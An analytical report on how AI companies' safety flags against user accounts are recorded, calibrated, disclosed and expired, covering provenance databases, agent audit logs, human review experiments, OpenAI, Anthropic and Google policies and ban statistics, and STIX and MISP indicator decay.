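Benchmarks contain a far higher share of violations than real traffic. Half of Eiras and colleagues' test items were harmful, for example, whereas the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* marked only 0.05% of real queries for refusal. Precision depends on the base rate of violations, so a detector's precision on a benchmark doesn't carry over to real use.

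The confidence attached to a flag also depends on how common violations are. LLaDA-Guard's formula for turning a score into a probability assumes that half of all items are violations. On that assumption, a confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is a violation. If only one item in 1,000 is a violation, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the real share of violations is often unknown.

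A low ECE on real traffic could be misleading too. Suppose a detector examines a million messages and flags 10,000 of them with a confidence of 0.9, but only 900 of those flags are correct. Its confidence in its flags is 81 percentage points too high. If it is perfectly calibrated on the other 990,000 messages, its overall ECE is about 0.8%, because flags make up only 1% of its verdicts. A company that wants to know how far to trust its flags has to check a random sample of them and calculate calibration for flags alone.

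## Experiments on the cost and usefulness of recording provenance

Keeping model versions, policy texts, scores and a polynomial for every decision takes computing time and storage. Experiments with databases, training pipelines and AI agents give some idea of how much. Other experiments test whether people judge an AI system's output better when they can see its sources, reasons or confidence.

### Provenance in a database

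ProvSQL, the PostgreSQL extension, gives each row an identifier and stores the provenance separately in a circuit, a network with one node for each input row and one for each + or ·. The restriction on the example account, c1·c2 + h·r, needs seven nodes: four flags, two products and a sum. If a shared payment card makes h·r count against fifty other accounts, the circuit stores that product only once.

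Sen and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of ProvSQL used TPC-H, a standard benchmark that generates business records such as orders and customers. Only six of its 22 query templates ran unmodified in ProvSQL, and none did in the two systems they compared it with. They added five simplified TPC-H queries and 18 of their own. They ran the tests on databases of 1 to 10 GB, using a consumer computer with 64 GB of memory.

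Overall, queries took about two to three times as long with provenance as without, and the ratio barely changed as the database grew. Two of the TPC-H queries slowed down more, but still took less than four times as long. A query that computes eight summary figures over the largest table did worst, running out of memory on databases larger than 2 GB. Adding up one account's penalty points should take little time or memory because it involves few rows. A monthly report on all flags by detector and category would be much more like the query that ran out of memory. Computing probabilities was also harder than recording provenance, with three of the 29 queries running out of memory even at 1 GB.

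GProM records provenance by translating each query into ordinary SQL for an existing database. On the smallest database, it completed 18 of the 29 queries, rejected eight and ran out of memory on three. It was generally slower than ProvSQL, although their times were close on one query. MayBMS, which computes probabilities, matched ProvSQL on four hard queries. It was noticeably faster on three of four queries adapted from its own benchmark, because it recognizes types of query that have a fast exact method. The comparison is rough because MayBMS no longer runs on modern systems, so the researchers had to run it in a virtual machine with a 2010 version of Linux.

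Many of the older systems are in a worse state. Perm and Orion, like Trio, depend on obsolete versions of PostgreSQL. MystiQ needs a version of Java that has been unsupported since 2009, and Orchestra no longer compiles because some of the software it needs was on servers that no longer exist. A company that keeps classification scores for seven years, as Anthropic may, should therefore be able to export the scores' provenance in a format that doesn't depend on one research group's software.

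The company may also be able to wait until someone asks for provenance before working it out. *Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (2024) describes PredTrace, which turns a description of a result into a search for the input rows behind it. In tests on 70 data pipelines, it added nothing to the running time of 65 and less than a second to each of the others. However, it returns only lineage, which can't show whether a restriction would still apply if one flag were withdrawn. To find out, the company would have to rerun the rule without that flag, using the rule and data as they stood at the time.

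### Training pipelines and AI agents

Training data goes through many processing steps before it reaches a model, and a flag on one item can easily get lost. *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2021) presents mlinspect, a tool that attaches an identifier to each row and carries it through filters, joins and conversions into numbers. The researchers timed four operations on 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows. For three of the four, the extra time grew in proportion to the number of rows. It was also large compared with the original running time, because mlinspect runs in Python and the operations it tracks use optimized C code.

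When a program merges duplicates, mlinspect tracks only one possible source, because Grafberger and colleagues judged full semiring provenance too slow. This shortcut could be dangerous for safety flags. Suppose a developer merges two hash lists' entries for the same abusive image. The record would name only one list, and if that list withdrew its entry, the developer might restore an image that the other list still identified.

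*Atlas* (2025) protects a model's history against tampering. It hashes each dataset and model, signs a statement of how the developer produced it, and includes the hashes of earlier statements in later ones. This added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. Atlas also puts start and expiry times in the tokens it uses to vouch for the hardware and software. This is a rare example of built-in expiry, but the expiry times don't apply to judgements about whether an item of data is safe.

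*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV model to cover AI agents' prompts, responses, model settings, tool runs and decisions. Souza and colleagues demonstrated it on an imitation of a 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which GPT-4o helps choose the settings for each layer of a metal part and each choice affects the next. A user can start from a bad decision, find the prompt and response behind it, and list the later decisions it influenced. An auditor would want to do the same with a bad flag. Souza and colleagues didn't measure how much the recording slows the agent, and their first version stored the agent's identifier and name but not its version.

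The most detailed measurements of the time and storage needed to record provenance come from *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026). Its record of each action includes which guardrail checked the action, the verdict, the policy version and any human approval, but has no field for confidence or expiry. In tests on mostly synthetic data, the median time to record an action was 48 microseconds (millionths of a second), and each record took 512 bytes. A plain log needed 20 microseconds and 272 bytes.

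The structured record was much easier to search. In one simulated incident, a keyword search for guardrail checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant, while a search of the guardrail field returned that entry alone. The researchers wrote both the incident and the searches, and a mature logging system would probably have done better than the keyword search.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tried tampering with the log. Linking each entry to the previous one by its hash, as in Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail, exposed reordered entries. It also exposed edits and deletions, except those of the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Adding hashes of whole batches exposed those too. Neither method could detect a second, conflicting version of the log that was internally consistent. Publishing each batch's hash on a blockchain exposed the second version, because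 its hashes didn't match the published ones. But no log of this kind can reveal an individual action that the company never sent to the recorder.

*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports median times for audit writes of 39 to 56 microseconds in a memory-only test, but 6.34 milliseconds in a real product that wrote to a database. In the product, the checks and writes still took well under 0.2% of the total time, because the language model was much slower.

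A more detailed log doesn't necessarily show why an agent acted as it did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, points out that a log may show an agent reading a web page and then sending an email, but not whether the page affected the email. To find out, a developer has to rerun the agent without the page or track how information flows through the agent. The survey recommends logging each step and using the rest of the budget to make runs replayable, instead of recording every token. The same advice would suit a company whose detectors are language models.

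### Safety claims that combine

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which attaches machine-readable safety claims to datasets, models and whole systems. One claim might be that an image classifier stays 85% accurate under a particular attack. A claim usually records how a component performed in a test, whereas a flag records a possible problem with one item. Both must stay attached to what they describe, and both can trigger automated decisions. Each claim has six fields (property, description, metric, value, evidence and context), which cover only part of what a flag record needs.

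| Field in the flag record | Nearest equivalent in a safety claim |
|---|---|
| Subject | A hash of the dataset or model, stored under evidence |
| Detector and version | The metric names the test, and the context can hold software versions |
| Evidence | A link to the test logs |
| Policy version | None |
| Confidence | None, though Zhao suggests adding confidence intervals |
| Date | None, though one example adds a timestamp |
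| Expiry | None |
| Status | None |

The framework also has rules for deriving new claims from old ones. In one example, a developer adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate to 8,000 that are 95% accurate, and one rule gives the combined collection an accuracy of 92%. Under another rule, the claim that a chatbot is truthful depends on separate claims about its data and its document search, much as h·r depends on both h and r.

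Zhao's rule for combining models is less convincing because it ignores how their errors are related. If two models that vote together have robustness values of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower value, 0.6, and calls this conservative. But if the pair is right only when both models are right, and they never fail on the same input, it will be right only 40% of the time. Combining flags without knowing how their errors are related has the same weakness.

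The paper tests the framework only by walking through one illustrative chatbot example. In the last step, the chatbot's factual error rate rises from 2% to 5%, which triggers an automatic rollback to the previous version. The 5% comes from an automated fact-checker's verdicts on 1,000 answers, so a faulty fact-checker could also trigger the rollback. Without a confidence field, the policy can't account for the fact-checker's unreliability. Zhao estimates that checking a large project's claims would take seconds, but gives no measurements. He also doesn't compare any calculated value with a test of the combined system.

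### Whether seeing the evidence helps people

The most useful experiment for designing a review screen is a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). An AI system and people recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore left those sentences to people and tried ten ways of helping them.

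| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain sentences and seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right without misleading them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made people rely on the AI too much. With practice, people stopped benefiting even from the search results and quotations, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

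The flag record should still hold the detector's confidence and reasons, but a reviewer probably shouldn't see them first. The company could show the reviewer the message, its context and the policy, ask for a judgement, and then reveal what the detector concluded. This would also make the reviewer's confirmation, r in the example account, more independent of the flag it confirms.

Explanations can increase people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, yet they became more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting its answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations helped more when they pointed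 to specific evidence in the question, which increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. The AI's stated confidence was a weak predictor of whether people changed their answers.

Showing alternatives has mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but did not rise significantly on the 76 of 122 questions it got wrong.

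People do seem to value the underlying evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. One group saw explanations of the verdicts, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used. All three groups rated those documents the most useful source of information, but people used them less when they had an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the type of explanation did not affect people's confidence in their decisions.

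Participants also tried to guess how reliable the documents were, although the researchers had hidden where the documents came from. That is a reason to show reviewers the source of a flag. The source has to be easy to see, because in an earlier experiment cited by Warren and colleagues, people clicked on the sources of an AI's answer only 22% to 28% of the time.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people reporting illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It tested evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, evaluative AI led people to classify content more accurately, but they didn't write better reasons for their reports. This help also didn't reduce excessive removals when the AI mistakenly suggested too broad a measure.

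These experiments deal mainly with accuracy, reliance and confidence, and provide little evidence about fairness. No published experiment appears to have tested whether banned users who are shown the full provenance of the flags against them find the decision fairer or contest it more successfully.

### What this means for a large service

The table is for a hypothetical service that checks a billion messages a day and flags 0.05% of them, the share of queries that the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* marked for refusal. It uses 512 bytes per record, as in the Agent Flight Recorder, and 6.34 milliseconds per database write, as in *Persona-Execution Separation*.

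| | Recording every check | Recording only flags |
|---|---|---|
| Records per day | 1 billion | 500,000 |
| Storage per day, without the messages | 512 GB | 256 MB |
| Total writing time per day | 73 days, so at least 74 writes at once | 53 minutes |

Even recording every check looks affordable for a large company. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar figure of half a terabyte a day for a million agent runs of a thousand recorded steps each, and reports that simple logging adds little delay compared with checks that call a model. Privacy is a better reason to record less, because a log of every check would contain details about the harmless messages of almost every user.

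Even if the company recorded only flags, a year of records would come to about 93 GB, which is more than researchers have tested. The largest database in the ProvSQL tests was 10 GB. The steady two-to-threefold slowdown might continue at 93 GB for simple rules, but reports that add up many flags could fail at much smaller sizes. ProvSQL also handles all access to its circuit through a single background process, which might become a bottleneck when thousands of rules run at once. Sen and colleagues timed queries, so their results don't show how long it would take to withdraw a million flags from a faulty classifier and update every decision that used them.

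Recording provenance only for stored flags would mostly be enough for appeals, as long as the company saves everything relevant when it creates the flag, including the scores and thresholds of any earlier detectors in a series. Rules with exceptions also need provenance for the records that can cancel a restriction, such as proof that a user is verified.

Recording provenance only for flagged messages would not be enough to show what the detectors miss or which messages they never checked. Daily counts of checks and errors would show how often checks fail, and a random sample of unflagged messages would help estimate how many violations get through. Sampling one message in 10,000 would add about 100,000 records a day, or 51 MB. But if one unflagged message in 10,000 is a missed violation, the sample would contain only about ten of them. The company would learn more by sampling heavily from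 messages that scored just below the threshold and recording the sampling rate, so that it can correct for the oversampling later.

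## What AI developers disclose about their flags

A large AI company could afford to store detailed records of its flags, according to the estimates above. Outsiders can't see those records, but they can compare what the companies publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all name the kinds of detector they use, describe some human review, and state how long they keep much of the data. None of them appears to publish how likely its flags are to be correct, or how long a flag counts against an account.

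### OpenAI's review stages

In April 2026 OpenAI described how it handles possible threats of violence in ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and other automated tools flag a conversation or an account. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material and the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

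When a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI staff investigate it further and assess the risk using structured criteria. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. It keeps its referral criteria flexible because someone may be planning an attack without mentioning the target, the means and the timing. OpenAI reports every instance of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, including requests for it, and bans the account at once.

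When a ban spreads to a person's other accounts, the later bans depend on the first one and on the evidence that the accounts belong to the same person. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company reverses an enforcement action if the user's appeal succeeds. OpenAI doesn't say there whether it also reverses the bans that followed from that action. With a provenance record, handling those bans would be a routine case of deletion propagation.

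OpenAI says it "may notify" users of the details and reasons when it acts against them. On its help pages, it tells users to check the notice for the reason and to appeal through a link in the email. OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, so users contest the decision rather than the flags behind it. Someone appealing a warning or closure should explain what the account was doing and why the decision was a mistake, which is hard to do if the notice is vague.

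A user of OpenAI's public forum, horiyuko157, wrote in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* that they had received a warning about "cyber abuse" after what they described as ordinary web development, and couldn't tell from the email which activity had triggered it. A reply recommended an appeal but added that "detailed detection information may not always be available". A single unverified complaint can't show how common such notices are.

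### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

OpenAI applies extra automated checks to models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. It warns developers that it is still calibrating these checks and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security work. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing them. For these customers, OpenAI can also block individual requests.

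The table shows the main actions. The last row describes the checks on GPT-5.6 models as OpenAI explained them in June 2026.

| Action | Trigger | What the user sees | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on one request, for customers with zero data retention | The request looks suspicious | The error code "cyber_policy", sometimes partway through an answer | It affects only that request |
| Loss of access for a user or a whole organisation | Suspicious activity passes an unpublished threshold | The same error code | After seven days, or earlier if support agrees |
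| Extra checks on every request from an account | A high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky | A notice that the request needs additional safety checks | When recent activity no longer meets the criteria and an unpublished period ends |

The first two actions produce the same error code, so a customer can't tell from the code alone whether OpenAI has blocked one request or cut off the organisation. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings as steps before cutting off a single user, but not before cutting off an organisation.

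OpenAI relies on identifiers supplied by its business customers to tell individual users apart. *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that customers create these identifiers by hashing each user's email address or username, which lets the customer trace activity to a person without revealing either to OpenAI. The link between a flag and a person therefore depends on the customer's records. If a customer mistakenly gives two people the same identifier, one could lose access because of the other's flags, and OpenAI would have no obvious way to notice.

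The seven-day limit applies to the restriction and may not apply to the flags. OpenAI doesn't say whether flags that contributed to one restriction also count towards the next. If they do, a user could regain access on the eighth day and lose it again after one more flag.

The checks in the last row applied across an account's products, so activity in the coding tool Codex could slow down requests in ChatGPT. They also covered requests unrelated to security or biology. Users could give a response a thumbs-down, but this didn't lift the checks. An older version of the notice read "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", so users could at least tell that OpenAI had counted several flags and what they concerned. The newer wording mentions only additional checks and extra time.

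A later version of the same help article, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer describes the account-level checks or how they end. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed the system or only the description. Anyone contesting a flag from June would need the June version.

OpenAI's Daybreak program lets security professionals apply for fewer blocks. If an applicant fails the identity check, OpenAI says its support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks. The applicant may get another attempt, but has no specific finding to challenge.

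Daybreak also provides a rare public example of a company withdrawing a batch of records that share a fault. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts, and emailed their owners about applying again. It must therefore have been able to identify which approvals depended on the faulty process. Because these records were approvals, withdrawing them restricted users, as it would under any rule that exempts verified users.

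### Comparable checks at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also blocks some cybersecurity requests as they arrive. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* distinguishes prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use", such as exploiting a vulnerability, which can have a defensive purpose. Anthropic blocks both by default but may permit dual uses for security professionals who apply. It expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work even after approval.

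The message users see names the policy area. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about new configuration options for git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code). The reply was an error message about "violative cyber content", with links to the usage policy and a form for requesting an adjustment. Judging by Helton's description, the flag was probably a false positive.

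Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access that the company has offered approved users since October 2026. The lowest covers work such as malware analysis, the middle adds authorized attacks on an organisation's own systems, and the highest covers tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The same request can therefore be a violation from one account and permitted from another. A flag record would need to include the account's access level at the time of the request, or a later reviewer might apply the wrong rule.

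Anthropic normally requires people in the program to let it retain their data so its staff can review automated flags. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses can use Claude, doesn't yet support that review. Anthropic therefore limits the program on Bedrock to organisations exempt from its retention rules.

Outside cybersecurity, Anthropic warns API customers, whose own software sends requests to the model, when violations across their whole account pass an unpublished threshold. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity. Members whose own accounts are in good standing see a notice of the hold when they log in, and can ask for a review. Anthropic thus separates a flag on the organisation from a flag on the person, which many of the notices described above don't do.

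Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of developers' Gemini API use, followed by possible human review. Staff may "confirm or correct" the automated classification, so Google must have a way to record that a flag was wrong. Google's possible responses range from an email about the customer's use case to limits on use, temporary suspension and permanent closure. A notice of suspension or closure includes a link for appeals.

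On Google Cloud, the company's service for larger customers, Google may log flagged prompts and have staff read them if the customer is on its standard online terms, but customers with a "Master Agreement" are exempt by default. For exempt customers, Google's staff have no routine way to discover that a flag on one of Google's own models was wrong.

Google Cloud also sells access to other companies' models. It calls some of these "Advanced AI", including several Claude and GPT models, and both Google and the model's developer use automated tools to investigate the logs for them. A flag on someone using Claude through Google Cloud could therefore come from either company. If the record listed the source only as "safety classifier", the user wouldn't know which company to ask.

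### How long the companies keep flagged content

For business use of its API, OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can include prompts, responses and classifier output. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* says the company may keep data about banned content and accounts to protect its services, and sets no such time limit. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic has a 30-day retention policy for business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

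| Service | What the company keeps | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Logs for abuse monitoring, including classifier outputs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI moderation service | Nothing for abuse monitoring | None |
| OpenAI ChatGPT, temporary chats | A copy for safety purposes | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI consumer services in Europe | Data on banned content or accounts | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic consumer accounts | Inputs and outputs of flagged chats | Up to 2 years |
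| Anthropic consumer accounts | Safety scores of flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Google Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that need investigation | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other developers | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

Some of these limits have exceptions. OpenAI may keep API logs for longer when the law requires it or when it needs to protect its services or other people from harm, and Anthropic may keep chats as long as necessary to combat violations. OpenAI keeps no log of the scores from its moderation service, so developers who want a record have to save the scores themselves.

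Retention periods have also changed. In September 2025 Google Cloud kept flagged prompts for up to 30 days; the limit is now 90 days. In 2024 Anthropic kept safety scores for seven years for all its products, whether or not a chat had been flagged. Its current page for consumers gives that period only for flagged chats. Keeping fewer scores on harmless chats protects privacy, but it may leave less material for studying what the detectors missed.

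A company can stop counting a flag without deleting its record, so none of these periods shows how long a flag counts. Anthropic could keep a score for seven years and ignore it after a month, or count it the whole time. OpenAI considers past violations when it chooses a penalty and says that further violations after a warning may lead to closure. It does not say when, if ever, a warning expires.

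A decision can also outlast its evidence. If Google closes a developer's account and the developer appeals 60 days after the flagged request, Google may already have deleted the prompt. A company could avoid this by keeping the evidence for each decision until the appeal period ends.

OpenAI's time limit on keeping what it calls safety summaries is the closest thing to a published expiry rule for a flag's weight. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these summaries as short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on how long ChatGPT should consider the earlier context, but OpenAI doesn't publish the time limit or describe any way for users to see or correct a note.

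In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. Older safety information can evidently be useful, but OpenAI doesn't break the results down by the age of the note, so they can't be used to choose an expiry date.

The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. This average could hide serious mistakes. About two-thirds of the notes could have scored 4 and the rest 5, or, if the lowest possible score is 1, about one in six could have scored 1 and the rest 5.

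### Flags without the content

In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor business customers without its staff seeing what they write (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can share the content to appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, and OpenAI keeps those for manual review.

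Under this arrangement, the person contesting a flag has more evidence than the company that acts on it, which is the reverse of the usual position. The arrangement protects confidential work, but it also makes the detector's precision hard to measure, because OpenAI can't check a random sample of flags. It sees only the content that customers volunteer, and they are more likely to volunteer it when they think the flag is wrong.

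A flag can also weaken a user's control over how their conversations are used. According to Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, Anthropic still uses conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of training. A false positive would therefore override the user's choice. Google says it doesn't train any models on the data it logs for abuse monitoring, so a wrong label on a logged prompt can't end up in the next classifier's training data.

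### The disclosures compared

The table compares what the three companies publish about individual flags on users.

| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Types of detector named; detector behind each flag not disclosed | Types of detector named, with child-safety reports counted by type; detector behind each flag not disclosed | Types of detector named; detector behind each flag not disclosed |
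| Confidence | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Expiry of a flag's weight | Not disclosed, though some restrictions end after seven days | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Notice | "May notify" users, with reasons; error code for some blocks | Warnings, block messages and a notice at login | May contact the customer |
| Appeal | Link in the notice, or a form | Form at login for bans; email for warnings | Link in notices of suspension or closure for the Gemini API; not disclosed on the Google Cloud monitoring page |

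A company may have information that is listed as "not disclosed". Anthropic stores scores, and OpenAI's rule for blocking an identifier after a "high-confidence" violation implies that it measures confidence in some way. The companies may also have good reasons for secrecy. If OpenAI published its threshold for suspicious requests, attackers could stay just below it. That argument is weaker for precision. Knowing that 60% of a detector's flags were correct would be of little use to an attacker but quite useful to a user appealing one of them.

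OpenAI has been more open about uncertainty when judging its own models. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a published report on the model's abilities, risks and test results, OpenAI explained that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity. It treated the model as if it did because it couldn't rule out the possibility. Later readers can see that the rating was a precaution. A restriction on a user can also be a precaution, but flags on users come with no comparable explanation.

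### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year, the number of appeals and how many succeed. It reported 1.1 million bans for July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for January to June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for July to December 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026). For January to June 2026, it reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year (Anthropic, July 2026).

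| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

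The figure in the last column more than tripled in 2026, but it is a poor measure of the error rate because only about one ban in 29 led to an appeal in that period, and the people who appealed were probably not typical. A paying customer banned by mistake has more reason to appeal than someone who opened thousands of accounts to send spam. Other people with good grounds for an appeal may open an account with a competitor instead.

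The possible error rates therefore cover a wide range. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, about 0.4% of bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans were wrong in total. Both estimates assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly and overturned bans only when they were mistaken. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

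Anthropic also lists several grounds for bans: repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service. A location ban may not involve a safety classifier, so a successful appeal against such a ban doesn't show how well the classifiers work. Anthropic doesn't split the totals by ground.

A change in the mix of grounds for bans could explain the jump in successful appeals without any detector getting worse. Suppose 3% of appeals over the usage policy succeed and 20% of appeals over location do. If location cases grew from almost none to 45% of appeals, the overall success rate would rise from about 3% to nearly 11%. Anthropic's descriptions of its bans don't show whether this happened. Its 2025 editions mention only violations of the usage policy, while the January 2026 edition adds the terms of service and the supported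 regions policy. But that edition covers July to December 2025, when only 3.3% of appeals succeeded, so the broader wording came before the jump.

Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans for each ground, whether or not the user appealed. If they checked 1,000 bans for one ground and found 30 mistakes, its error rate would be about 3%, give or take one percentage point.

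The child-safety figures in the July 2026 edition are more informative because Anthropic counts most of them by the type of detector that led to the report, a form of provenance that is rarely published. Of 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Another 193 concerned other offences, such as grooming. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

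This breakdown shows that about 84% of the reports began with a match to a known file and about 13% with a model's judgement about a file that nobody had confirmed. If the classifier turned out to be faulty, about 2,000 reports would be in doubt rather than 15,000. Amazon's total of more than a million mistaken reports shows how useful that distinction could be.

Comparisons with earlier periods are less reliable. Anthropic reported 421, 613 and 5,005 items to NCMEC in the three previous half-years, but those figures count pieces of content, and one report can contain several. The detectors also changed. Anthropic's two 2025 editions mention only hash-matching, and classifiers first appear in January 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish how many reports from either kind of detector proved correct.

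## Flag formats in other fields that record source, confidence and expiry

The large AI developers don't disclose confidence or expiry for their flags. Computer security has long had standard fields for both, and the social network Bluesky uses labels that can expire. California's police agencies share a database of suspected gang members from which old records must be deleted. These systems offer some evidence of whether people fill in such fields correctly and act on them.

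### Threat warnings in STIX

Many security companies, government agencies and volunteers use STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression), a format that software can read, to warn one another about malicious files, links and servers. OASIS, the standards body that maintains STIX, approved version 2.1 in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). In STIX, an indicator describes something to look for, such as a file's hash or a server's address. The following fields in OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) matter most for tracing an indicator and letting it expire.

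| Field | What it holds | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| created_by_ref | Who created the indicator | No |
| created, modified | When the creator first wrote the record and last changed it | Yes |
| confidence | The creator's confidence, from 0 to 100 | No |
| valid_from | When the indicator starts to count | Yes |
| valid_until | When it stops counting | No |
| revoked | Whether the creator has withdrawn it | No (false unless stated) |

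An indicator without a valid_until date has no set expiry, and one without a confidence figure leaves recipients to decide how far to trust it. A stated confidence of 80 is only the creator's estimate, which the format doesn't require to be well calibrated.

STIX records the period when an indicator is valid separately from the record's edit history, much as a bitemporal database does. Only the creator can revoke an indicator, and revocation is permanent, so a creator who revokes one by mistake has to issue a new one under a new identifier. Anyone else who thinks an indicator is wrong can publish an opinion disagreeing with it, but the indicator stays in force for recipients who ignore opinions.

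### MISP's decay curve

STIX indicators keep the same confidence until they expire, unless the creator changes it. MISP, the threat-sharing platform mentioned earlier, can lower a score gradually. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, give the formula

score = base score · (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ)).

Here t is the time since someone last reported seeing the item, τ is the time at which the score reaches zero, and δ controls how early the score falls. A small δ keeps the score high until near τ. Each new sighting resets the score to its base value.

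The base score ranges from 0 to 100 and depends on the tags users have attached to an item and how much the recipient trusts its source. For example, if the two have equal weight, a tag average of 0.75 and a source trust of 0.85 give a base score of 50 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.85 = 80. The calculation ignores MISP's "Confidence cannot be evaluated" tag, so an item with that tag can still get a high score from its other tags.

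Iklody and colleagues work through the case of a hacked web server that spreads malware. The internet provider gives the server's owner a week to fix it before cutting it off, so τ is 7 days. They want the score to halve after 48 hours, the time they assume blocklists need to take effect, and they set δ to 0.55. With a base score of 80, however, their formula gives

80 · (1 − (2/7)^(1/0.55)) ≈ 72

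after two days, when it should give 40. The right value of δ is about 1.81. Since 1/1.81 is about 0.55, they probably wrote down the exponent where δ belonged.

| Days since the last sighting | Score with δ = 0.55 | Score with δ = 1.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 78 | 53 |
| 2 | 72 | 40 |
| 4 | 51 | 21 |
| 6 | 20 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

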